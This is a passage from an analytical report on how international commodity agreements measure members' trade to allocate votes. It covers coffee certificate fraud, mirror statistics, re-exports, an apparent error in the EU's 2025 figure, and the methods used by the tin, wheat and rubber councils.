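| Stolen forms and stamps | Stamps missing from the accounts | Too low, if nobody sent a green copy |
| Form X coffee sold to a member | An export to a non-member, and often a stray Form O | Correct, but with the wrong destination |

In most of these cases the exporter's recorded total is correct or too low. Only certifying a neighbour's coffee as its own inflates the total, and that false claim was the hardest to detect from the certificates.

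### Closing the ports

The first agreement relied on importing members to turn away coffee without certificates, but the largest importer, the United States, could not do so at first. In 1965 the Senate Finance Committee reported on a bill to let the President prohibit imports from members without a certificate of origin. The report described certificates as a statistical check on exports and a way to detect quota violations. Until such a law was in place, shippers could send uncertified coffee to the United States at little risk.

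From 1967, members also limited the coffee they bought from non-members. Before then, a trader could have passed off diverted coffee as a non-member's crop. The limits left room for only a small amount of such coffee, and each false consignment reduced the amount of genuine non-member coffee that members could import.

In the 1980s, the U.S. Code's *Importation of Coffee Under International Coffee Agreement, 1983; Presidential Powers and Duties* (2023) let the President bar any member's coffee that arrived without a valid certificate. He could also limit coffee imports from non-members while quotas were in force. These powers lasted until October 1989.

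Customs seized 11.2 million pounds of coffee (about 85,000 bags), worth about $15 million, in the six months before May 1983, according to a *Journal of Commerce* report that Sandler & Travis cited. The total does not separate coffee with forged certificates from diverted coffee or coffee whose papers were merely defective.

### Who bore the loss

Sandler & Travis objected that these seizures punished the wrong people. It argued that most importers received documents from a foreign shipper and could not tell whether they were false, yet they lost the coffee and could face civil penalties up to its value. The firm also argued that the coffee law allowed Customs to refuse entry but did not mention seizure, and that because coffee was duty-free, there was no tariff revenue to protect. It wanted Congress to rely on the agreement's own sanctions against exporting members. The firm sent its letter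 four days after the Senate hearing, which had lasted eight minutes and had not covered forged certificates.

The firm was arguing on behalf of importers, but its point about incentives is sound. At 1971 prices for Brazilian coffee, a trader who bought at 25 cents a pound and sold at 41 would break even if Customs seized 39% of his shipments. If he also had to pay a penalty equal to the selling price, he would break even at about 20%. These figures leave out freight, forgery and the risk of prison. But if he had already sold the coffee to an unsuspecting importer, the seizure cost him nothing, and he could continue as long as he found new buyers. Seizures still gave importers a reason to check their suppliers.

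On 6 August 1984, Customs seized 62 containers of green coffee at San Juan, Puerto Rico, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Seaside Realty Corp. v. United States* (1985). The containers held 2,475,840 pounds, or about 18,700 bags, which the government valued at $5 million. The government sought to keep the coffee under the smuggling statute. Seaside Realty, the apparent owner, argued that this required a conviction or at least an indictment, and there was neither.

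In *US v. Approx. 2,475,840 Lbs. of Coffee Beans*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Puerto Rico ruled for the government on 16 April 1985. The judge reasoned that the case was against the coffee itself and that Congress had rewritten the statute in 1948 so that forfeiture would not depend on a conviction. No appeals court had yet decided the question. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether anyone had smuggled the coffee, and it did not concern coffee certificates, so the seizure is weak evidence of certificate fraud. The ruling made it easier for Customs to act against suspect cargoes whose shippers were abroad.

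### How much coffee got through

Only estimates of the total exist. One from 1973 put shipments above quota at 9% of annual quotas in 1965–66 (about 4 million bags) and perhaps 8% in 1966–67 (about 3.6 million bags). Shipments above quota then fell significantly, after the American bill of 1965 and at the same time as the limits on non-member coffee. Both may have helped, but the timing alone does not show how much each contributed.

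These estimates include coffee that members shipped openly in excess of their quotas and omit any neighbour's coffee that an agency certified within its own quota, so they do not measure fraud. The American seizures of 1982–83 are no better, because they cover only what Customs caught in one country. Even so, they give a rough idea of how much fraud could affect votes. If one exporter had shipped 85,000 bags on false papers every six months, the 170,000 bags a year missing from its record would reduce its total by between one and two votes under the present formula.

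## When exporters' and importers' records disagree, and goods pass through third countries

Even if a trader forges a certificate of origin for a coffee shipment, customs officials in the country where it arrives make their own record of it. Statisticians call the paired export and import records of the same trade mirror statistics. A commodity body can use them to check a member's export return without relying on the member's own papers. However, the two records seldom agree, even when everyone is honest.

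### Measuring the gap

The mirror gap is the difference between the two records as a share of the exporter's:

mirror gap = (importer's figure − exporter's figure) ÷ exporter's figure

In 2016 Vietnam recorded exports of $38,450 million to the United States, and the United States recorded imports of $43,773 million from Vietnam. The U.S. figure is $5,323 million higher, or about 14% of Vietnam's figure.

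These figures come from Phan and Nguyen's *Applying ‘mirror statistics’ in cross-border trade administration*, which compares Vietnam's customs data for 2013 to 2016 with the figures its trading partners reported, for 18 export markets and 19 suppliers. The paper treats a gap of 5% to 10% as normal, a range taken from a study by CEPII, a French research centre, of more than 200 countries and 5,000 products between 1994 and 2007.

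By that standard even the American gap is too wide in three of the four years. Phan and Nguyen describe the gaps for the United States, Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong as inside or close to the normal range, but in their table Hong Kong's imports range from 6% below Vietnam's figure to 24% above it. A gap of 10% or 20% is therefore weak evidence that anyone has misreported.

### Why honest records differ

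Freight and insurance account for most of the normal gap between the two records' values. Exporters usually value goods at the port of loading, while importers add the cost of the voyage. The gap grows with distance and the weight of the goods.

Votes under the 2007 coffee agreement depend on the number of bags traded, so freight costs do not affect them. Freight costs would affect votes under the 2022 agreement, which allocates half of the proportional votes according to the value of trade. Most of the effect would cancel because all importing members would include freight, but a country with an expensive shipping route would appear to buy slightly more coffee than it does.

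Goods shipped late in one year may be recorded as imports in the next. Suppose an exporter ships 100,000 bags one December and 150,000 the next, and the voyage takes a month. The importer's figure for the second year includes the first December's cargo but not the second's, so it is 50,000 bags lower than the exporter's, although both countries counted correctly.

The two customs services may also classify the same goods under different tariff headings. The International Coffee Organization asks importing members for their imports by month, form of coffee and origin, but not by tariff code. In 2005, when its statistics committee wanted figures for soluble coffee under two tariff codes, the secretariat had to take them from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

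Goods that the buyer sends back can stay in the exporter's figures without entering the importer's. This is a bigger problem for a voting formula than a difference in freight charges, because it adds weight to the exporter's total.

Statistical offices also withhold figures that would reveal one firm's business. If a country has only one soluble coffee factory, its office may report the factory's exports under a miscellaneous heading, while the buyers' countries publish their imports as soluble coffee. The gap between the two records then looks very large, although the offices on both sides know the right figure.

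False invoices can widen or narrow the gap. An exporter who wants to pay less export tax, or to keep dollars from his government, understates the export, which widens the gap. An importer who wants to pay less duty understates the import, which narrows the gap or turns it negative. If the buyer and seller show both customs services the same false invoice, the gap looks normal.

Phan and Nguyen report the common view that import records are more reliable than export records, because governments watch imports to collect tariffs. The argument is weaker for green coffee, which generally enters the EU free of duty, so the EU loses no tariff revenue if the weight or origin is recorded wrongly.

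### When the goods stop on the way

The largest gaps in the Vietnamese comparison involve third countries. An exporting country normally records the last destination it knows of, while an importing country records where the goods originated. If a cargo changes hands in Hong Kong, Vietnam can therefore record it as an export to Hong Kong while Germany records it as an import from Vietnam.

In 2016, Vietnam recorded exports of $5,961 million to Germany, while Germany recorded imports of $9,777 million from Vietnam, 64% more. The Netherlands recorded 27% less in imports from Vietnam than Vietnam recorded in exports to it. Phan and Nguyen attribute this to the Rotterdam effect, in which Vietnam counts cargo that lands at Rotterdam and goes on to other countries as exports to the Netherlands.

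Vietnam recorded $15,554 million in exports to Germany, France, Poland and the Netherlands combined, while the four importers recorded $20,785 million, or 34% more. Vietnam's papers naming the wrong one of these four countries would not explain the gap, because those errors would cancel in the combined total. Some of the goods may have gone through Belgium, which the comparison leaves out, or through Asian ports. Others may have been counted twice.

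*Mirror Study of Vietnam's International Merchandise Trade* (Phan and Nguyen, 2017) explains how records can disagree when goods from Vietnam cross the Netherlands on their way to Germany. The Dutch may record an import from Vietnam and an export to Germany, or a re-export, or nothing at all. Germany may name either Vietnam or the Netherlands as the source. If the Dutch record an import and Germany also names Vietnam, one cargo is counted as two imports from Vietnam.

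Vietnam's own imports show the reverse. In 2016 Hong Kong recorded $9,356 million of exports to Vietnam, but Vietnam recorded only $1,498 million of imports from Hong Kong. Singapore recorded $11,354 million, and Vietnam $4,763 million. Vietnam presumably recorded most of the difference as imports from the countries that made the goods.

| Trade in 2016 | Exporter's figure ($ million) | Importer's figure ($ million) | Mirror gap |
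|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam to the United States | 38,450 | 43,773 | +14% |
| Vietnam to Germany | 5,961 | 9,777 | +64% |
| Vietnam to the Netherlands | 6,012 | 4,364 | −27% |
| Vietnam to China | 21,944 | 37,172 | +69% |
| Vietnam to Cambodia | 2,199 | 1,416 | −36% |
| Hong Kong to Vietnam | 9,356 | 1,498 | −84% |
| Singapore to Vietnam | 11,354 | 4,763 | −58% |

The gap with China probably has more to do with the land border. Phan and Nguyen attribute it to goods that leave Vietnam over mountains, through forests and by river without passing a customs post. In a case like this, the importer's figure is the better measure of what the exporter sold.

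The gap between Vietnam's and Cambodia's records matters most for a voting formula. Phan and Nguyen attribute it to goods that land in Vietnamese ports on their way to Cambodia. Vietnam records them as its own exports, but Cambodia does not record them as imports from Vietnam because they originated elsewhere. If they are right, Vietnam's export total includes goods that no Vietnamese firm made. The gap was $783 million in 2016, less than half of one percent of Vietnam's exports, but transit goods could make up much of the export total of a smaller country with a busier port.

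For 2015, the table lists Cambodia's imports from Vietnam as zero, while Vietnam recorded $2,410 million in exports to Cambodia. The zero almost certainly reflects missing data. An automated calculation would give a gap of −100%, which could be mistaken for a real discrepancy.

Phan and Nguyen inferred these causes from geography, trade practice and, for the 2017 paper, interviews with specialists. They did not trace consignments from one customs service to the other, so they cannot tell how much of a gap each cause explains. They acknowledge that it is hard to know which country's record is right.

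A coffee-growing country does not lose votes if it names the wrong destination, because the coffee formula counts exports to all destinations. The error can inflate the figures for the transit country, whose recorded exports may rise by the full weight of the cargo, and for any group of importers that adds up its members' arrivals.

### General trade, special trade and net trade

How much re-exported goods add to a transit country's trade figures depends on whether its statisticians use the general or the special trade system. Under general trade, they count goods when they enter the country's territory, including goods that go into a customs warehouse or a free zone, an area that customs treats as outside the tariff border. Under special trade, they count imports only when customs releases them for use in the country, and leave out goods re-exported from a warehouse. Neither system counts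 goods that merely cross the country on a lorry or change ships there.

Suppose 1,000 bags of Vietnamese coffee arrive at a customs warehouse in Antwerp. A Belgian roaster takes 300, a German roaster takes 600 and a Norwegian firm takes 100. Belgium's figures could come out in three ways:

| How Belgium records the coffee | Imports | Exports | Imports less exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trade | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
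| Special trade; only the Belgian roaster's coffee clears customs in Antwerp | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Special trade; the German roaster's coffee also clears customs in Antwerp | 900 | 600 | 300 |

Net trade, the difference between imports and exports, is 300 bags however Belgium records the shipments. It measures what a country adds to the supply or uses, so it is zero for a port that goods only pass through.

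But calculating net imports requires accurate figures for both imports and re-exports. If a port imports a million bags and re-exports 950,000, its net imports are 50,000. If its customs service misses 2% of the re-exports, net imports appear to be 69,000, 38% too high. Basing votes on net imports would therefore make them least reliable for the busiest ports.

The coffee agreements use net trade to classify a member as exporting or importing, and gross trade to divide the votes within each category. The text printed in the Irish Treaty Series (2007) separately defines a producing member as one that grows coffee in commercially significant quantities, so a country that grows none could still be an exporting member. It would seldom qualify, because its own people drink some of the coffee it imports, which usually leaves its exports below its imports.

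Gross import figures count coffee twice when one importer re-exports it to another. Switzerland grows no coffee, yet Eurostat recorded 80,000 tonnes of coffee coming into the EU from there in 2019, according to Comunicaffe's *The EU imported 50 million bags of coffee worth €7.5b in 2019*. If all of this was roasted, it took about 1.6 million bags of green coffee to make. Switzerland imported 3.2 million bags that year, so about half of its imports were counted again in the EU's.

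Switzerland held 42 proportional votes for 2021/22. If the International Coffee Organization had deducted that much coffee from Swiss imports every year and left other members' figures unchanged, Switzerland would have held about 23. The organisation's *Re-exports of coffee* (2012) traces re-exports by importing countries back to 1965, so the secretariat has long known about them, but Article 12 does not subtract them.

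### A neighbour's crop or metal

Smuggled goods leave a country without a record and often reach the world market as a neighbour's produce. The usual cause is a better price across the border. In the 1970s growers and traders in Uganda, where the state marketing board paid far below the world price, carried coffee into Kenya. Brazilian coffee crossed into Paraguay to escape Brazil's levies on export earnings. Cocoa farmers in Ghana have sold their beans in Côte d'Ivoire and Togo when the fixed official price at home was lower, and beans have moved the other way when prices reversed. Because this trade is unrecorded, all estimates of the quantities are rough.

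When coffee passes through a third country, a coffee body credits it to the country named on the certificate. Once a Kenyan agency had certified a Ugandan load, the coffee counted as Kenyan for every later purpose. A cocoa body that relied on recorded exports would likewise credit Togo with Ghanaian beans shipped from Lomé.

Mirror statistics don't help here, because the importing country copies the origin from the papers. If Kenya's agency and German customs both record foreign bags as Kenyan, the mirror gap is zero even though both records are wrong. The remaining check is to compare exports with the harvest. This works well for a country with a small crop, such as Paraguay, but badly for a large grower, where a few hundred thousand foreign bags fall within the ordinary error of the crop estimate.

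At the 2025/26 rate of about 133,000 bags a vote, smugglers would need to move some 400 truckloads of 20 tonnes every year for four years to shift one coffee vote. Coffee from the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo has long left through Uganda. In the International Coffee Organization's July 2021 table, Congo's recorded exports averaged 165,000 bags a year. If another 165,000 bags a year had been exported as Ugandan coffee, Uganda, which was then a member, would have gained about one vote.

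Singapore's trade in tin and rubber was legal and far larger in proportion to its own output. The island produced hardly any tin ore and little rubber, but it exported large amounts of tin metal and rubber. Its smelters refined ore from Malaya and other parts of the region, and its dealers bought, graded and shipped rubber from Sumatra and Borneo.

Customs rules often assign goods to the country where they last changed substantially, and smelting turns tin ore into metal. A customs service could therefore correctly record tin mined in Malaya and smelted in Singapore as Singaporean. If a tin or rubber body had divided its votes by gross exports, Singapore would have received votes as one of its leading exporters. To give those votes to the countries with the mines and plantations, a body had to count production, or exports less imports.

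### European coffee imports for 2019

The EU is the largest case of goods counted on the way. It votes as one member, but coffee moves constantly between its countries. The coffee organisation's vote basis tables contain three quite different figures for the Union's imports in 2019:

| Table | EU imports in 2019 (bags) | United Kingdom | What the EU figure appears to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 85,652,892 | No line | Imports of 28 countries, with trade among them |
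| July 2021 | 53,023,356 | 5,554,364 | Coffee from outside the Union only |
| July 2022 | 80,057,044 | 5,554,364 | Imports of 27 countries, with trade among them |

In July 2022, the International Coffee Organization listed imports for each of the 27 European Union member states, and these figures add up to the Union's total. Germany's figure is 22.4 million bags. Because each country's figure covers all its imports, the total must include coffee traded between members, such as coffee that Germany bought from Belgium or that France bought from Germany.

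Adding the United Kingdom's 5.6 million bags to the July 2022 total gives 85.6 million, within 42,000 bags of the July 2020 figure. The International Coffee Organization did not list the United Kingdom separately in 2020 and noted only that it used consolidated data from Eurostat. The two totals therefore almost certainly measure the same thing, except that the 2020 total includes the United Kingdom and the 2022 total does not.

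The July 2021 figure is 27 million bags lower than the one a year later, and trade between member states explains the difference. Eurostat counted 50 million bags from non-EU countries in 2019. Its figure is in plain weight, rounded to the nearest 100,000 tonnes, whereas the organisation's is in green bean equivalent, which is higher. Conversion could account for the gap between 50 and 53 million bags, but not for 27 million, because, according to CBI's *What is the demand for coffee on the European market?*, green coffee makes up over 95% of European imports.

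Industry figures support the same conclusion. The European Coffee Federation, an industry association, put green coffee imports by the 27 countries at 53.8 million bags in 2018, according to Comunicaffe's *Europe’s green coffee imports recovering, but still below pre pandemic levels* (2025). The July 2021 table has 51.5 million for that year, and the July 2022 table has 78.2 million. The federation also estimates that people in the Union consumed about 42.2 million bags in 2023. Eurostat recorded imports of 45 million bags from outside the Union that year, according to Comunicaffe (2024), while the coffee organisation's tables have 77.8 million. Consumption and storage do not account for the difference of more than 30 million bags.

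The same coffee can be counted more than twice. If a bag of green coffee clears customs in Antwerp, and a German roaster buys it and sells the roasted coffee in France, it appears in the Belgian, German and French import figures. Roasting drives off water, but the factor of 1.19 used to convert roasted coffee to its green equivalent restores most of the lost weight, so the bag is counted as roughly three.

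The International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the distribution of votes among importing Members* (2010) had already used this method, adding up the imports of the member states. The exception is 2021. The July 2021 table gives no reason for the change, and the July 2022 table gives none for changing back.

The two methods overlapped for a few months. In February 2022 the secretariat redistributed votes using an average of 82.5 million bags for the Union, carried over from the July 2020 table. By 21 March it was using 51.4 million, the 2017–2020 average under the narrower method, which counts only coffee from outside the Union. That method is probably the better measure of what the Union buys from the growing countries, but the 2007 treaty does not clearly require either one.

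### The 104.3 million bags of 2025

In July 2025 the International Coffee Organization put the Union's average imports for 2021 to 2024 at 81.2 million bags. When it issued the distribution of votes for 2025/26 on 22 September, the average was 104.3 million. Trade between member states cannot explain the increase, because the July figure already included it. The Union's figure for 2021 in the July table is 80.2 million bags, almost the same as the sum of the member states' figures in the 2022 table.

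The explanation is in the other rows. Japan's average fell by about 14,000 bags between the two documents, and those of the other five importing members stayed the same:

| Importing member | July 2025 average (bags) | September 2025 average (bags) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 81,214,653 | 104,289,764 |
| Japan | 7,142,147 | 7,127,884 |
| Norway | 721,327 | 721,327 |
| Russian Federation | 5,931,846 | 5,931,846 |
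| Switzerland | 3,755,213 | 3,755,213 |
| Tunisia | 504,883 | 504,883 |
| United Kingdom | 5,033,958 | 5,033,958 |
| Total printed | 104,304,026 | 127,364,874 |

The Union's July figure plus the September figures for the other six members comes to 104,289,764 bags, which is exactly the Union's figure for September. Someone seems to have copied the total for all importing members into the Union's row, so the new total counted the other six members twice.

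A copying error is by far the most likely cause, because two unrelated numbers of this size would hardly ever match to the last bag. The organisation has not published an explanation in its distributions. On these figures, the Union's trade share should have been 77.9%, not the printed 81.9%, and Japan's should have been 6.8%, not 5.6%.

The mistake appeared in at least two council documents. The International Coffee Organization repeated the figure for the Union in a revised distribution issued on 14 October, during the council's session in Honduras. Its March 2026 redistribution cites the same revised basis table as the two earlier documents. Members could object to the July figures until 1 September, but the wrong number seems to have appeared only after that date.

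### What the ceiling absorbed

None of these revisions changed the Union's votes. It had 666 votes with the February 2022 figure of 82.5 million bags, the March figure of 51.4 million and the 2025 figure of 104.3 million.

The reason is the two-thirds ceiling, which limits a member to 666 votes. In International Coffee Organization's *Initial distribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2021/22* (2022), the Union's 51,351,921 bags are 68.85% of all members' imports. There are seven importing members, so 35 votes are basic and 965 are proportional:

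votes before the ceiling = 5 + 965 × 0.6885 = 669

The ceiling removes three of these. The formula gives 756 votes on the July 2025 average and 795 on the mistaken September average, and the ceiling reduces both to 666.

The copying error in the Union's figure does not affect the other importers' votes either. Once the Union has its 666 votes, 334 remain. The six other importing members receive five each and share the remaining 304 in proportion to their own imports, so Japan would have 99 votes for 2025/26 with or without the error.

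But on the narrow method, the Union was close to losing votes. With the other six members' imports unchanged, it would have begun to lose them if its average for 2017 to 2020 had been below about 50.4 million bags, less than a million under the actual figure. Its imports from outside have probably dropped since then. Eurostat's 45 million bags for 2023 is in plain weight, and the European Coffee Federation's 48.3 million for 2024 covers only green coffee, so neither can be used directly in the formula. If the correct average for 2021 to 2024 were 47 million, the Union would have 652 votes.

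Because contributions follow votes, moving those 14 votes would make the six smaller importers pay 0.7% of the budget that the Union would otherwise pay. Those six therefore have a reason to prefer the method that counts German coffee again in France. The move would not change who can block a decision, since the Union could still do so alone.

Small corrections matter more to these six than very large ones do to the Union. One proportional vote among them corresponds to about 76,000 bags of average imports. The International Coffee Organization put Russia's imports for 2023 at 5.40 million bags in its 2024 table and at 5.85 million a year later, a difference of one vote for Russia. Switzerland's figure for 2024 is 3.86 million bags of coffee in all forms, but the European Coffee Federation counted 4.01 million of green coffee alone. A difference of that size in all four years would change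 Switzerland's total by two votes.

Under the 2022 agreement, which sets no maximum on contributions, an extra 23 million bags on the Union's row would raise what it owes.

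## How tin, wheat, rubber, cocoa and sugar bodies established trade shares

The coffee organisation counts some European coffee two or three times because it allocates votes according to gross imports. Other commodity bodies avoided this problem by using other measures. The tin council used the output of each country's mines, the wheat council used the quantities governments had promised to buy or sell, and the rubber council used exports minus imports.

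### Tin: what came out of the mines

The International Tin Council, in London, administered six agreements from 1956. It tried to steady prices by limiting exports and running a buffer stock, a store of metal that it bought when prices were low and sold when they were high. The buffer stock ran out of money in October 1985, and the council never recovered.

The United Nations' *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1982), the last of the tin treaties, gave 1,000 votes to producing members and 1,000 to consuming members. Each member started with five votes. The council divided the rest of the producers' votes according to their shares of mine production, and the rest of the consumers' votes according to their average consumption of tin metal over three calendar years. No member could have more than 450 votes.

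Mine production meant the tin content of concentrates, the cleaned ore that a mine sells to a smelter. Smelter output did not count, so Singapore would have received no votes for its trade in smelted metal. Brazil used much of its own tin, so the treaty based its share on net exports instead.

The treaty's annex listed nine producing countries, but only four had joined when the agreement began in July 1982. On the annex percentages, their votes would have been:

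| Producing member | Share of production in the annex | Votes among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 35.15% | 441 |
| Thailand | 19.28% | 244 |
| Indonesia | 18.62% | 236 |
| Australia | 5.95% | 79 |

The percentages also determined whether the agreement could enter into force. Definitive entry required producers with 80% of listed production to join, and these four producers had 79%. The consumers that had joined accounted for about 49% of listed consumption, when even provisional entry required 65%. The governments that had joined then used a clause that let them put the treaty into force among themselves.

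Because the tin council counted consumption, it avoided the problem the coffee organisation had in Europe. If a tonne of tin landed at Rotterdam and a German factory used it, only West Germany's figure rose. The European Economic Community then cast the combined votes of its member states. But customs records did not show where tin was consumed, so consumption figures depended on what firms told their governments. The council had used the same three-year average since at least 1970. Under the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Fourth International Tin Agreement* (1971), it reviewed the consumption figures every spring and applied new ones from 1 July.

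Producing members had to send the council their latest 12 months of production figures within three months. The council could also ask for data on stocks, trade and costs, although a member could withhold anything it thought would harm its essential security interests. During export control, members also reported the tin they had not yet exported, which gave the council a rough check on the production figures. Tin that a country had mined but neither exported nor used should have been in its stocks, so a member that overstated production by 1,000 tonnes also had to overstate its exports, domestic use or stocks by the same amount.

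Overstating production was also expensive, because producers had to finance half of a 30,000-tonne buffer stock in proportion to their production percentages. With all nine producers in the agreement, each extra percentage point would have cost a member the price of 150 tonnes of tin. By contrast, a coffee exporter that overstates its trade pays only a slightly larger subscription.

### Quarters that the tin council left out

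When it computed votes, the tin council ignored production from control periods, the periods for which it had restricted exports. The restrictions held production down, so counting those periods would have let past quotas shape future votes and quotas.

At its first session, the International Tin Council calculated shares from production in the last four quarters before any control period. If no control period followed, it would use 24 months of production a year later and 36 months of production after that. If it did impose controls, it had to wait for four consecutive quarters without them before recalculating the shares. It would then add production in those quarters to production in the four quarters before the controls began. It could not use figures more than 42 months old.

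The council limited exports from 1982 until its collapse, so under these rules the percentages set at the first session should have changed only when membership changed. A country that opened a large mine in 1983 would have gained no votes from it.

Another rule stopped a member's percentage from falling by more than a tenth in 12 months. Malaysia's 35.15% could not have fallen below 31.6% in a year, even if half its mines had closed. This protected members against one bad return, but it made growing producers wait for a larger share.

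A member could also lose percentage points by exporting less than its quota, though the council could be more lenient if the member had given up its unused tonnage early enough for others to use it. As with coffee in 1983, a member that fell short therefore had some reason to pass off a neighbour's ore as its own.

### When tin counted as exported

The 2007 coffee agreement does not say when coffee becomes an export. The tin agreement settled the question country by country, in an annex that named an official act or a document for seven of the nine listed producers:

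| Country | Tin counted as exported when |
|---|---|
| Australia | The government issued an export permit or, for tin that needed no permit, certified that it had left a smelter |
| Bolivia | It passed customs for payment of export duty; for ore that a foreign smelter processed for a fee, the mining ministry issued a permit for the metal |
| Indonesia | Customs cleared it, or certified concentrates that a smelter had weighed under customs supervision |
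| Malaysia | Customs weighed the concentrates, or the metal, for export duty |
| Nigeria | A smelter had received and weighed the concentrates and officials had passed them for royalty; otherwise, the railway issued a waybill |
| Thailand | The Department of Mineral Resources certified that a Thai smelter had received and weighed the concentrates; otherwise, it issued an export permit |
| Zaire | An approved carrier issued a bill of lading for the whole journey; failing that, customs issued export documents |

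Tin could thus count as an export while it was still in the country. A Thai miner's concentrates counted once a Thai smelter had weighed them, perhaps months before the metal was shipped. Officials already had a reason to check the weight at that point. In Malaysia and Nigeria, the reason was tax, because the government lost revenue if the recorded weight was too low. Quotas created the opposite incentive, since a lower recorded weight left more tin to sell. Ore that smugglers took past the smelter went unrecorded.

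The early cut-off also helped inland producers. A delay on the railway from Zaire's mines to the coast could not push a shipment into the next quarter's quota, because the carrier's document had already fixed the date.

Tin exported during a control period counted against quota unless the owner had completed the listed formalities before the period began. Producers who expected limits from 1 April could therefore rush to have their concentrates weighed in March and ship the metal later without using quota. The council could close this loophole by revising the annex, but only with the consent of the member concerned.

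These export rules governed quotas directly but affected votes only through the penalty for falling short of a quota. Exceeding a quota brought separate penalties. A member that went more than 5% over in one period could have to give the buffer stock tin or cash equal to the excess. If it went more than 1% over across four periods, the council could cut each of its next four quotas by a quarter of the excess, or by up to half. An excess of 1,200 tonnes could therefore reduce its quotas by a total of 1,200 to 2,400 tonnes. For a second offence, the member could also lose up to half its share of the buffer stock when the council wound up the stock.

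Members took disagreements over figures to the council. A majority of members, or members holding a third of the votes, could make the council consult a panel before deciding. The producers and the consumers each named two people to the panel, one with experience of the matter and one with legal standing, and these four chose a chairman.

### Wheat: votes from promises

The Australian Parliament's *International Wheat Agreement Act 1949* (1949) reproduces a treaty that based votes on guaranteed quantities of wheat, not trade statistics. Each importing country guaranteed to buy a stated quantity a year, and each exporting country guaranteed to sell one. The council divided 1,000 votes among importers and 1,000 among exporters in proportion to their guarantees. Every member had at least one vote, and there was no upper limit.

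Importers and exporters each guaranteed a total of 12,418,000 tonnes a year. Britain's 4,819,000 tonnes would have given it 388 of the importers' votes, and Canada's 5,527,000 tonnes would have given it 445 of the exporters' votes. Liberia promised to buy 1,000 tonnes and would have received one vote only because that was the minimum.

Each vote therefore stood for about 12,400 tonnes of promised trade. An importer that wanted another vote had to accept that exporters could make it buy that much more wheat at the minimum price, which would have cost about $680,000 at the first-year minimum of $1.50 a bushel. It also needed exporters to promise more, since the council could raise the quantities on one side only if those on the other rose by the same amount. A false trade return would not have gained a government any votes, and an exaggerated promise could have been very costly.

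Countries bargained over the quantities they promised, and a country's guarantee could differ widely from its total trade. *International Wheat Council*, a note in the journal *International Organization*, reports that West Germany asked for 1,800,000 tonnes when it applied to join, while Haiti asked for 28,000 and Costa Rica for 30,000. West Germany's requested figure would have made it the second-largest importing member by votes.

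The council did keep records of trade, to see whether members had kept their promises. It entered a sale against both countries' guarantees if it met these conditions:

- The price lay between the treaty's minimum and maximum.
- Both countries still had part of their guaranteed quantity to fill.
- The loading period fell within the crop year, which ran from August to July.
- The two countries had not agreed to leave the sale out.

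If both countries agreed, the council waived the price condition for sales under contracts made before the treaty's trading rules took effect.

One or both governments reported each wheat sale to the council, which recorded it and notified both. Either government could object within a set period, and the council then reviewed the entry and corrected it if the objection was sound. The council also regularly sent every member the running totals. A member could ask the council to reduce an entry if the wheat would probably not be loaded in time.

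This was a better check than a yearly table that stands unless someone objects. Neither government could easily invent a sale without the other noticing, and the buyer and the seller often wanted different things from the same entry. When the world price was above the treaty maximum, an entry used up part of the importer's right to cheap wheat and discharged part of the exporter's duty to supply it. When the price fell below the minimum, the exporter had the right to sell and the importer had the duty to buy.

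The wheat council also had a rule for wheat that one importer resold to another. If, for example, the Netherlands bought 20,000 tonnes of Canadian wheat and resold it to Belgium, the council moved the 20,000 tonnes from the Dutch record to the Belgian one, provided both importers agreed. Canada's record stayed the same. Without the deduction from the Dutch record, both importers would have been credited with the same cargo, as can happen in coffee.

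Every 72 tonnes of flour counted as 100 tonnes of grain. If the two governments disagreed about whether a flour price fell within the treaty's limits, either could ask the council to decide, and the sale went into the record only if the council accepted the price.

The record left out all sales beyond the guaranteed quantities and, apart from those under the older contracts, all sales outside the price range, so nobody could have used it to work out a country's share of the wheat trade.

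A government that could not meet its guarantee had to give evidence. If an importer cited a shortage of foreign currency, the council had to seek the opinion of the International Monetary Fund, provided the country belonged to it. Exporters could cite a short crop. If the council granted relief, it lowered the guarantee and redistributed the votes, so the member could lose influence.

The present body, the International Grains Council, works under the Grains Trade Convention of 1995. According to a European Parliament summary, this convention extended the old wheat treaty to all grains and changed the basis for votes, and therefore for contributions. Because of this wider scope, any comparison of members' trade has to put wheat, maize and barley on one scale. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)167* (2025) reproduces a proposal that the EU vote to extend the convention until 30 June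 2027.

### Rubber: exports less imports

Natural rubber had a buffer stock too, under agreements of 1979, 1987 and 1995. At the 1995 negotiations, UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, circulated a draft that gave exporting members 1,000 votes in total and importing members the same. Each exporting member would have one initial vote, except those whose net exports were below 10,000 tonnes a year.

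The remaining votes depended on net trade. The council averaged exporters' trade over five calendar years and importers' over three, leaving out the latest year, for which returns might still have been coming in. The five-year average was a year longer than the coffee organisation's, so one year of false or unusual figures had less effect.

Counting only net exports would have given Singapore few votes for the rubber its dealers imported and re-exported, but the rule required accurate figures for both imports and exports. A country that recorded all its rubber exports but missed some of its imports would have looked like a larger producer than it was.

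Members of the rubber agreement also had some say in whether they counted as exporters or importers. *千九百九十五年の国際天然ゴム協定(その1)*, the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' bilingual text of the 1995 agreement, defines an exporting member as one that exports rubber and has declared itself an exporting member, subject to the council's agreement. The same rule applied to importing members. The coffee agreement instead determines each member's side by calculation.

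Besides the members' returns, the council drew on information from other international organisations. According to another UNCTAD conference text, it also had to estimate production, consumption, exports and imports for the following six months at least once every half-year. These forecasts gave the secretariat its own figures to compare with members' returns.

As with tin, small differences in the shares had large consequences at the start of an agreement. The 1987 rubber treaty could begin provisionally only when governments with 75% of listed net exports and 75% of net imports had joined, which happened in December 1988, according to the United Nations. UNCTAD's *Decision* (1997) records that five exporting governments with 97.329% of net exports had joined the 1995 agreement, along with fifteen importing governments with only 73.484% of net imports. These governments met in Geneva on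 6 February 1997 and put the agreement into force among themselves. Both sets of shares came from tables the negotiators annexed to the treaty, so a later correction to a country's trade returns could not have changed the result.

### Cocoa: certificates, levies and bean equivalent

Early cocoa agreements controlled trade at the border, much as coffee's did. Under the 1972 agreement, members paid for a buffer stock through a charge of up to one US cent a pound, or about $22 a tonne. The charge was due when cocoa first left or entered a member country, and a certificate served as proof of payment. The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC) No 3135/73 of the Council* (1973) required importers to present a certificate for cocoa beans, paste, butter and powder.

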